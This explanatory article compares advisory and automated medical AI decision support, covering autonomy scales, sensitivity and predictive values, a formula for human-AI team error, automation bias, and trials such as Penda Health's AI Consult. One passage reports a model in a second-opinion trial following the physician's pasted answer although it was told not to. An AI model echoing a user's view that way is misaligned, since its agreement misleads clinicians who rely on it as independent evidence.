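# Advisory and automated AI decision support: how the evidence required and the human baseline depend on how much a system acts alone

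## What separates an AI that advises from one that decides?

AI decision support is software that takes in data about a case, such as a photograph, a scan or blood results, and returns a judgement. An advisory system gives that judgement to a person, who makes the decision. In an automated system, the judgement takes effect without a person approving that case first. A partly automated system settles some cases alone and passes the rest to a person.

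All of these exist in medicine. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* illustrates the difference with two tools for chest X-rays. One gives a radiologist the probability that a film is abnormal, while the other picks out the normal films and writes their reports without a radiologist. Regulators have already let automated products onto the market, including LumineticsCore, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease caused by diabetes) in the United States, and ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays in the European Union.

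An advisory product and an automated one can use identical software, but the consequences of its mistakes differ, and that affects how good the software has to be.

### One classifier, four uses

A hypothetical classifier labels photographs of skin lesions "cancer" or "not cancer". A hospital could use it in at least four ways.

The classifier could serve as a second opinion, which the dermatologist sees only after examining the lesion and writing down a verdict. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) call this the sequential workflow in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. If the classifier wrongly calls a melanoma harmless, the error harms the patient only if the dermatologist abandons a correct verdict. The classifier may also catch a cancer that the dermatologist missed.

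The hospital could instead show the classifier's answer before the dermatologist has decided anything, which the same paper calls the concurrent workflow. The dermatologist can still overrule the answer, so the formal safeguard is unchanged, but there is no longer an independent verdict to compare it with. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that AI advice can anchor clinicians to a particular diagnosis. This anchoring can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to rejecting it.

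Suppose the classifier sorts patients into "yes", "no" and "maybe". A "yes" books a biopsy, a "no" sends the patient home, and a "maybe" passes the decision to the dermatologist, which is called a deferral. A pathologist examines the tissue after a "yes", which can reveal a mistake, but by then the patient has had a needless procedure. No one checks a "no", so the only safeguard against a wrong one is the rule that selects the "maybe" cases.

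In the final version, the tool has no "maybe" category. It discharges everyone it clears and sends everyone else to the clinic. Nobody at the hospital can catch a missed melanoma before the patient is discharged. The hospital may discover the error only afterward, if the patient notices the lesion growing and comes back or an audit finds the case months later.

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, can both advise and decide. It assesses the lesions of people whom a GP has referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and technologies, assessed it in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes the outcome as a conditional recommendation for three years while more evidence comes in. According to Skin Analytics,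 DERM can discharge patients with benign lesions by itself, but NICE wants a dermatologist to review patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest on a six-type scale. The same software can therefore have different degrees of autonomy for different patients.

NICE's *The technologies* lists the cost of the human check as an extra £8.20 per referral if health service staff review the case remotely, or £17 for a second read by the company's own dermatologist. The same document excludes Moleanalyzer pro, a rival product that also assesses pigmented lesions, because it is intended to inform biopsy decisions and NICE was assessing triage tools.

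### What the scales of autonomy put in order

Most scales of medical autonomy borrow from one for cars. *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary by the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out six levels, from 0 to 5, based on who controls steering and speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when the system cannot cope. At level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver watches the road. At level 3, the system also watches the road, and the driver only has to respond when prompted to take over. A level 4 system can cope even if the driver does not respond, but only in some kinds of driving, such as a slow traffic jam. A level 5 system can drive on any road and in any condition that a human driver could manage.

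The levels are unevenly spaced. Between levels 2 and 3, the machine takes over the job of noticing trouble from the person, which is a much bigger change than adding automatic braking to automatic steering. SAE International also says its levels are "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", so a higher level does not mean a better car or settle who pays after a crash.

Danielle Bitterman and colleagues applied the idea to medicine in 2020 with a five-level model. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists the levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. According to *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement of the proposal, the model is meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. It grades autonomy by risk factors, which *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence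 in Cardiovascular Imaging* restates as who monitors the patient and responds, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and the setting in which the algorithm runs.

The yes/no/maybe sorter is an example of conditional automation. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2021) describes a system at this level as one that diagnoses without supervision under predefined conditions, with a radiologist who must be available whenever those conditions aren't met. They can easily go unmet because hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and imaging protocols, and a model trained on a narrow set of these may fail elsewhere.

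Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy &amp; Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, add a column for who makes the final decision and carries the responsibility. Their example is drug dosing:

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides and bears responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; standard care | Human |
| 1 | Shows a recommended dose | Human |
| 2 | Changes the dose while doctors continually check | Human |
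| 3 | Changes the dose and alerts a human when it is very uncertain | AI |
| 4 | Changes the dose with no human backup | AI |

At Level 3, unlike at the lower levels, the system must identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, because nobody is watching for them. The last column is harder to accept as it stands, because a program cannot be sued. Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, address this by defining an autonomous system as one that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. *When Doctors and AI Interact* questions whether responsibility can move so neatly from doctor to designer as automation rises, because so many people contribute to the instructions an algorithm follows.

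Festor and colleagues also argue that demands on a level 1 system can be "quite low", since clinicians could manage without it, much as drivers can find their way without satellite navigation. That is plausible when the system gives a second opinion after the doctor has decided. It is much less plausible when the advice comes first, if the anchoring that Jia and colleagues describe is real. Both uses are level 1, since the scale does not distinguish advice given before the doctor's decision from advice given after it.

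*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) proposes four levels for language models, the technology behind chatbots, and attaches different evidence to each. At L0 the model explains, for example, what an MRI scan is, and testers check whether the explanation is accurate, complete and readable. At L1 it pulls facts out of records and sources, such as a medication list from a discharge note, and testers check whether anything is missing and whether each statement traces back to its source. At L2 it says whether a particular patient should have an MRI, and testers check whether its confidence matches how often it is right, whether it can say "don't know", and how often its advice breaks a guideline. At L3 it drafts the order and queues it for sign-off, and testers must check every command it issues to the hospital's software. Errors at lower levels carry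 into higher ones, so an L3 agent that misreads the medication list can draft a correctly written order that doesn't fit the patient's needs.

Even an L3 system only produces a draft, which a clinician must review before anything happens, so the whole scale covers advisory systems. Other scales include systems that act alone. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses a scale from A0, where the agent only suggests, to A3, where it completes multi-step tasks autonomously.

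An automation level means little unless the scale and the task are named, and the scales disagree even on whether a fully autonomous medical AI exists. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives* places IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) at full automation. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts medical agents into three levels and finds that no current system fully reaches the highest. Under the definitions used for driving automation, a tool that looks for one disease in one kind of photograph would be level 4 at most, because level 5 requires working in all conditions.

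### Output, authority and the chance to disagree

The form of an AI system's output does not determine who decides, and assuming that it does causes some of the confusion between advisory and automated systems. An output can be a score ("12% likely to be melanoma"), a recommendation ("discharge") or an action (sending the discharge letter). A system that outputs only a score can be more autonomous than one that outputs a recommendation. If a hospital automatically discharges every patient who scores below 5%, the decision is automated, but a "discharge" recommendation on a dermatologist's screen is still advice.

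The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, largely by its output. CPT is the set of codes American doctors use to report their services. Software counts as autonomous if it derives and interprets its findings without a doctor's involvement. There are three levels of autonomous software. At Level I, a doctor must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens. At Level III, it acts at once and continues unless a doctor intervenes. A Level I product is therefore autonomous under Appendix S, but it is an advisory system in the sense used here, and Abramoff and colleagues would not call it autonomous.

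Levels I to III differ in who has the formal authority to approve, cancel or override. That authority can change without any change to the algorithm. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines and logs them. In one version the user had to confirm each entry, in another the system logged it and offered an undo, and in the last the system did everything itself. The recognition process was the same in all three, so accuracy could not explain any difference in how much users trusted the system or felt in control.

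Formal authority still does not guarantee a real chance to disagree. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses "role" to mean what the design expects of someone, whatever that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver". The level of automation also describes the design, so it doesn't show whether the driver is paying attention.

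In a clinic, a dermatologist might have an hour to sign off forty images that an AI system has cleared. That leaves ninety seconds for each, perhaps without the patient's history or a view of the lesion itself. The dermatologist can still overrule the system, but has limited means to judge when to do so. Ye and colleagues point to studies in which users ignored alerts or accepted too many suggestions, which left gaps in oversight even where the system's accuracy was reasonable. The law may also give doctors a reason to agree with the system that is unrelated to the patient. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the doctor responsible for a decision made with AI assistance, but that commentators warn doctors could also face liability for ignoring a tool once it becomes part of standard care.

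For hospital robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves or overrides. This is clumsier than a single autonomy level, but it gives a hospital more information. The hospital would still need a measurement of how often people catch the system's errors, because a description of the design can't provide it.

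### Counting the errors

To count errors at all, somebody has to say what the right answers were. The reference standard is the test or expert verdict that a study treats as the truth; for a skin lesion it might be a biopsy. Suppose that the imaginary classifier sees 1,000 patients, that 50 of them have skin cancer by the reference standard, and that the results are these:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
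|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the lesion | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Classifier clears the lesion | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the classifier flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, here 760 of 950, or 80%.

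Those two figures describe how the classifier performs on patients whose true condition is known. A patient with a result needs to know how likely that result is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have cancer, 45 of 235, or about 19%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are free of it, 760 of 765, or 99.3%. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 80.5%.

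Accuracy is the least helpful of these measures, because a program that cleared every patient would be 95% accurate on this group and still miss all 50 cancers.

Predictive values also change with prevalence. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would clear 660 people in 1,000. Of those, 20 would have cancer, or one in 33, compared with one in 153 before. In a pharmacy where 1% have cancer, the negative predictive value would rise to almost 99.9% without any improvement in the classifier. This matters when products move to a new setting. HospiMedica International's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) reports that Skin Analytics has introduced a smartphone version of its system for primary care and pharmacies, where cancer is likely to be rarer than among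 urgent hospital referrals.

The people who deploy a classifier can also move its threshold, the score above which it flags a lesion. Suppose they lower it until sensitivity reaches 98% and specificity falls to 60%. The classifier then misses only one cancer among the original 1,000 patients, but it flags 380 healthy people. Its accuracy drops to 62%, while its negative predictive value rises to 99.8%. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history* gives the same figure for DERM's accuracy in ruling out cancer. Such a figure describes only the patients whom the system cleared, not how many healthy people it flagged, and readers can't judge it without knowing the prevalence.

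The two settings of the imaginary classifier suit different jobs. If it discharges patients alone at the original threshold, five people in every 1,000 go home with an undetected cancer. At the lower threshold, only one does. The 380 false alarms do comparatively little harm here, because those patients go to the clinic they would have attended anyway.

When the AI only gives a second opinion, the ranking can reverse, and a dermatologist might well prefer the setting that misses more cancers. Suppose the dermatologist also catches 45 of the 50 cancers, the two make unrelated mistakes, and either one's suspicion is enough for a biopsy. Then even at the original threshold, both miss the same cancer in only about one in 2,000 patients, though this could rise to one in 200 if they tend to miss the same cancers. The lower threshold would reduce that further, but it would also produce up to 380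 false alarms per 1,000 patients, each a reason to biopsy healthy skin.

When the dermatologist sees the classifier's advice before deciding, the table cannot show how well the two will do together. That depends on how often the dermatologist follows the classifier when it is wrong and overrules it when it is right, and the pair could do better or worse than either alone. The same accuracy figure can be enough for one use and too low for another because the table counts the classifier's errors, while whether those errors reach patients depends on who is placed to catch them and how often they do. Whether the figure is enough also depends on what care the patients would have got without the classifier.

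## What must be measured when a clinician makes the final decision?

When an AI system is advisory, patients depend on team performance, which is the accuracy of the final decisions clinicians make with the AI. The AI's stand-alone performance, its accuracy before anyone acts on its output, is only part of that. Without the AI, the same patients would see the same clinicians, so the useful test compares clinicians who have the AI with similar clinicians who don't. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* frames the question for clinical practice this way and recommends measuring the team's diagnostic accuracy, the time to a decision, physicians' confidence and how well the tool fits into their work.

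Clinicians using the system must be compared with clinicians of the same kind working without it, because the benefit depends heavily on who gets the help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model found the diagnosis and none of the others did. A rheumatologist would probably have recognised more of these diseases unaided, so the trial can't show what the model would add in a specialist clinic.

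### Reader studies, crossovers and trials in live care

In a reader study, many clinicians (the "readers") each judge many stored cases for which the researchers already know the right answers. The study needs many readers because clinicians differ in skill and in how readily they take advice, and many cases because some are harder than others. If only three radiologists read 500 scans, the result may not apply to other radiologists.

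*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a reader study of CORA, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded an answer, looked at CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

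This design pairs every assisted decision with an unassisted one by the same person, so it shows who changed their mind and in which direction. But the assisted answer always comes second, so some of the gain could come from a second look at the question. The design also can't represent the concurrent workflow, where clinicians see the advice before they give any answer.

In a crossover study, half the readers begin with the AI and half without it, and later they swap, ideally after a gap long enough for them to forget the cases. Each reader is still compared with themselves, but the AI-assisted readings no longer benefit from always coming second. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used this design to test PulmoFoundation, which helps pathologists interpret lung tissue.

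Readers in both kinds of study know they are being tested and have no other patients waiting. Only a trial in live care can show what clinicians do with advice in practice. Such a trial usually can't assign the AI patient by patient, because clinicians would apply what they learn from it to patients they see without it. In the Kenyan trial described below, researchers therefore randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the AI, a design called cluster randomisation. This reduces statistical power, since patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. But a trial in live care lets researchers follow what happens to patients, which they can't learn by checking readers' answers against a key.

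### A formula for the team's errors

When a decision has only two possible answers, the team can go wrong in two ways. The AI is wrong and the clinician accepts its answer, or the AI is right and the clinician rejects it:

Team error = P(AI wrong) × P(accepted when wrong) + P(AI right) × P(rejected when right)

Suppose the AI is wrong in 6% of cases, and clinicians accept 60% of its wrong answers and reject 5% of its right ones. Accepting wrong answers leads to errors in 3.6% of cases (0.06 × 0.60), and rejecting right ones leads to errors in another 4.7% (0.94 × 0.05), so the team's error rate is about 8.3%. If clinicians working alone are wrong in 10% of cases, the AI has helped, but the team still makes more mistakes than the AI would alone.

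Other acceptance rates give very different results:

| AI error | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60% | 5% | 8.3% |
| 6% | 90% | 5% | 10.1% |
| 6% | 100% | 0% | 6.0% |
| 6% | 60% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |

The AI in the last row makes two-thirds more mistakes than the one in the first row, but its team makes far fewer. This could happen if its mistakes were easy to spot, such as calling a tattoo a melanoma, or if it displayed the evidence so that clinicians could check it quickly. A hospital that compared only the stand-alone accuracy of the two would choose the AI whose team makes more mistakes.

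The formula also shows that a clinician improves on the AI only if they catch more of its mistakes than they reject of its right answers. In the first row, the clinician catches 2.4 mistakes in every 100 cases and rejects 4.7 right answers. To break even, they would have to reject no more than about 2.6% of right answers. A more accurate AI is harder for the same clinician to improve on. If the AI's error rate fell to 1% and the clinician still caught 40% of its mistakes, the limit would drop to 0.4%.

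A single error rate gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, so it's better to apply the formula to sick and healthy patients separately. The imaginary skin classifier from earlier wrongly cleared 5 of 50 cancers and wrongly flagged 190 of 950 healthy patients. With the acceptance rates from the first row, the dermatologist would accept three of the five misses and overrule about two of the 45 correct warnings, so the team would miss slightly more than five cancers. False alarms would fall from 190 to 152. The team's overall error rate would therefore be lower than the classifier's, even though the team would find no more cancers.

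Chanda and colleagues published enough counts to apply the formula to real physicians. The counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians did worse with CORA's help than CORA did alone. Slightly more than half of their 128 final errors (67) came when CORA was right, although the study's title warns of false reliance. The other 61 came when CORA was wrong. The questions had more than two options, so a physician could reject a wrong answer from CORA and still choose another wrong one.

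### How teams compare with clinicians and with the AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many tasks besides medicine, and each one measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium to large effect, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

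The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below its own 73%. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

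Some of this pattern would appear even if people's judgement never changed. When an AI is wrong in 27% of cases, people have many mistakes to catch and fewer correct answers to wrongly override. With the acceptance rates from the first row of the table, the team's error rate would be about 20%, compared with the AI's 27%. But the same rates make a team worse than an AI with a 6% error rate.

The experiments also varied widely, and they predate most current language models. Later medical trials have mostly found the same ordering, though less clearly. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their scores, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

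One possible reason was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the physician's and discussed where they disagreed. In a randomised trial of 70 US physicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% unaided and 82% after consulting the AI. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either team, so the better design had closed most of the gap but hadn't clearly improved on the software alone.

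Pooled results from the language-model trials are still inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a model scored 4.9 points higher, but the effect expected in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

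*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues, more optimistically, that collaboration can outperform either partner alone. Its examples include AI drafts of chest X-ray reports, which made radiologists faster and more sensitive without lowering overall quality. Drafting may well suit human-AI teams better than choosing between diagnoses. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams gained an average of 0.19 over the better partner alone in tasks that involved creating something, though this could have been due to chance, and lost an average of 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing between options.

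The experiments may also have understated how well people can work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Where studies provided both explanations of the AI's answers and feedback on the outcome, teams tended to do better than either partner alone (0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (−0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The finding is still a reason to test clinicians after they have used a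 system for a while as well as on their first day.

### When clinicians accept wrong advice

Automation bias raises the second term in the formula, the share of the AI's wrong answers that clinicians accept. This share is hard to measure when the AI is good, because it gives few wrong answers. In Chanda and colleagues' 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong only 48 times. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of those cases (35%), but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 49%.

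Researchers can get around this by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

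The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. Only three of the cases contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore the AI did not protect these physicians from bad advice, but it can't establish a team's error rate in practice, because a usable product wouldn't be wrong in half of all cases. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice, not with the physicians' unaided judgement.

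Published figures for automation bias can differ widely because they use different denominators. In the PulmoFoundation trial, 12 observations met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. They made up 0.2% of all AI-assisted observations, including those in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, Chanda and colleagues' 35% becomes 2.3%. A hospital can use the lower kind of figure to see how often harm occurred with that AI and those cases. It doesn't measure how well clinicians resist a wrong answer when they are given one, which is the figure used in the formula.

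The evidence on whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's errors is discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the CORA study, physicians adopted right advice 34% of the time when they thought no citation supported it and 76.9% when they thought at least one did. But they resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they thought no citation supported it and only 34.8% when they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the physicians seem to have treated apparent support as a reason to believe CORA, even when it was wrong.

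A warning about the specific case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a numeric rating and traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light also wouldn't help with a mistake that all the models shared, and might make it more convincing.

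Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that most "decision support" gives doctors finished conclusions that compete with their own judgement, and that adding an explanation doesn't change this. They would prefer tools that help doctors reason, for example by tracking how a patient's condition changes over time. Such tools could reduce automation bias because doctors would have no verdict to accept, but doctors would also lose the benefit of the AI's correct verdicts.

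Another common proposal is to show clinicians the AI's opinion only after they have decided, but some evidence counts against it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, which also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside the case. The AI's advice was presumably right most of the time, and anchoring on right advice helps, so these average results don't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

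The AI's second opinions may also not have been independent. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the researchers saw signs that the model's analysis followed the physician's, although it was instructed not to. If the model agrees with a physician for this reason, its agreement is not evidence that the physician is right.

### When clinicians reject right advice

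Rejecting correct advice, the opposite of automation bias, gets less attention, perhaps because it looks just like an ordinary human error. Psychologists call a general reluctance to take a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises an argument that this aversion appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. Clinicians can also reject good advice because it arrives too late or because the system has interrupted them too often.

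All of these problems came up at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied Penda's AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background of the medical record. When a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, AI Consult checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave their decision unchanged.

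Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the system in "shadow mode", recording the alerts without displaying them. This provided a baseline, because clinicians fix some of the problems that trigger a red alert before the visit ends even without seeing the alert. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so displaying the alerts was making little difference.

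Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so it worked on how clinicians received them. It had already moved the checks earlier, because a clinician who has explained a treatment to a patient is reluctant to take it back. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions" and told each clinician how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

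Clinical results then improved too. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the first month, the AI group made 4% fewer treatment errors than the other group, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the main period, it made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The underlying model was still GPT-4o, but Penda had also adjusted its instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the coaching alone.

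The study covered 39,849 visits, but its evidence on patients' health is weak. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not significant. The panel judged written records, so a prompt to write fuller notes could raise the ratings without changing the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

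Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested AI Consult more rigorously at Penda. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

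Experts again rated the AI group's written work more highly, and that group's odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. Better plans may have failed to change outcomes because most patients in primary care recover anyway, or because 14 days was too short. The researchers also caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations suggested detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

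The trial offers rare evidence of how clinicians respond to advice in real care. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the outputs behind red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Even an accurate advisory system can't improve care much if clinicians leave so much of its good advice unused.

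Pressing clinicians to clear every alert risks making them accept more bad advice as well as good. Penda tracked unresolved red alerts and praised clinicians who had few, but that measure counts a sensible refusal as a failure. In the later trial, the experts judged 4% of the outputs somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) cites evidence that excessive alerts lead clinicians to ignore or override them unsafely. It also cites a system that reduced inappropriate prescribing by asking clinicians to briefly justify an override. Because such a prompt slows disagreement without forbidding it, it should help when alerts are mostly right and do harm when they are mostly wrong.

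### Does a human in the loop lower the performance bar?

People often argue that an advisory system can meet a lower performance bar than an automated one because a clinician will catch its mistakes. The formula makes it possible to test this. Suppose the hospital requires that the final decisions be no worse than those of an unaided clinician with a 10% error rate. An AI acting alone meets that requirement if its own error rate is 10% or less. If a clinician reviews every case and rejects 5% of right answers, the highest error rate the AI can have depends on how many wrong answers the clinician accepts:

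| Wrong advice accepted | Highest AI error rate that keeps the team at 10% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 55% | 10% |
| 60% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 5.3% |

If reviewers accept only a fifth of the AI's wrong answers, the AI can be wrong in a third of all cases. If they accept 55%, it has to be as accurate as if it acted alone. Above 55%, it has to be more accurate than that, because the reviewers reject more right answers than wrong ones. If reviewers rejected 10% of right answers, those rejections would use up the whole error allowance, so the AI could never be wrong.

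This calculation covers accuracy only. A hospital may want a clinician involved for other reasons, such as noticing a problem that the software wasn't built to find or explaining a decision to the patient. It may also care more about missed disease than false alarms, and should then set a limit for each. But if the argument for a weaker AI is that a clinician will catch its mistakes, the hospital has to know how many clinicians catch. The value of human review of DERM's decisions depends on how often reviewers reverse a wrong discharge and how often they cancel a right one.

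Measuring this takes many cases. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a study needs 10,000 cases to collect about 100 wrong answers, and fewer still will involve the disease that matters most. Researchers can get an answer sooner by planting errors, but reviewers who see a mistake in every other case may become more suspicious than those who see one in a hundred. It makes sense to plant errors during testing, and then have the hospital record the AI's output and the clinician's decision in a sample of live cases and check both against a reference standard.

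The acceptance rates also depend on working conditions, so a rate measured in a relaxed reader study can't justify using the system in a rushed clinic. A new version of the software needs new measurements too, even if it is more accurate, because its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot and reviewers who almost never see a mistake may stop looking for them.

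## What must a system show before it acts alone?

When an AI acts alone, nobody corrects its mistakes or overrides its right answers, so its own error rate determines how many errors reach patients. Stand-alone performance is therefore the central measurement for an automated system. That measurement alone isn't enough, because a clinician who reviews every case does several jobs that accuracy doesn't measure.

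### The jobs a reviewer leaves behind

An automated system needs a way to recognise inputs it can't handle. A dermatologist can ask for another photograph if the first is blurred, and will notice if it shows something the software was never meant to assess, such as a rash or a mark under a toenail. The system has to catch these cases itself, and its evaluation has to include the patients who produce them. If 40 of every 1,000 photographs are unusable and a study drops them, its results describe only the other 960 patients, but a clinic has to do something with all 1,000. An intention-to-screen design is safer because it accounts for everyone who enrolled, including people for whom the software gave no answer.

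Software may confidently label a sharp image of the wrong thing, which can make that image more dangerous than a blurred one. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, recommends adversarial testing, in which developers run a system on worst-case inputs to learn how it fails. It also recommends reporting results separately by skin type, age and the lesion's position on the body, because a good average can hide poor performance in a particular group.

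Averages also don't show how serious each miss is. Missing a melanoma confined to the top layer of skin counts the same as missing a fast-growing nodular melanoma, but a delay is far more dangerous for the patient with the nodular one.

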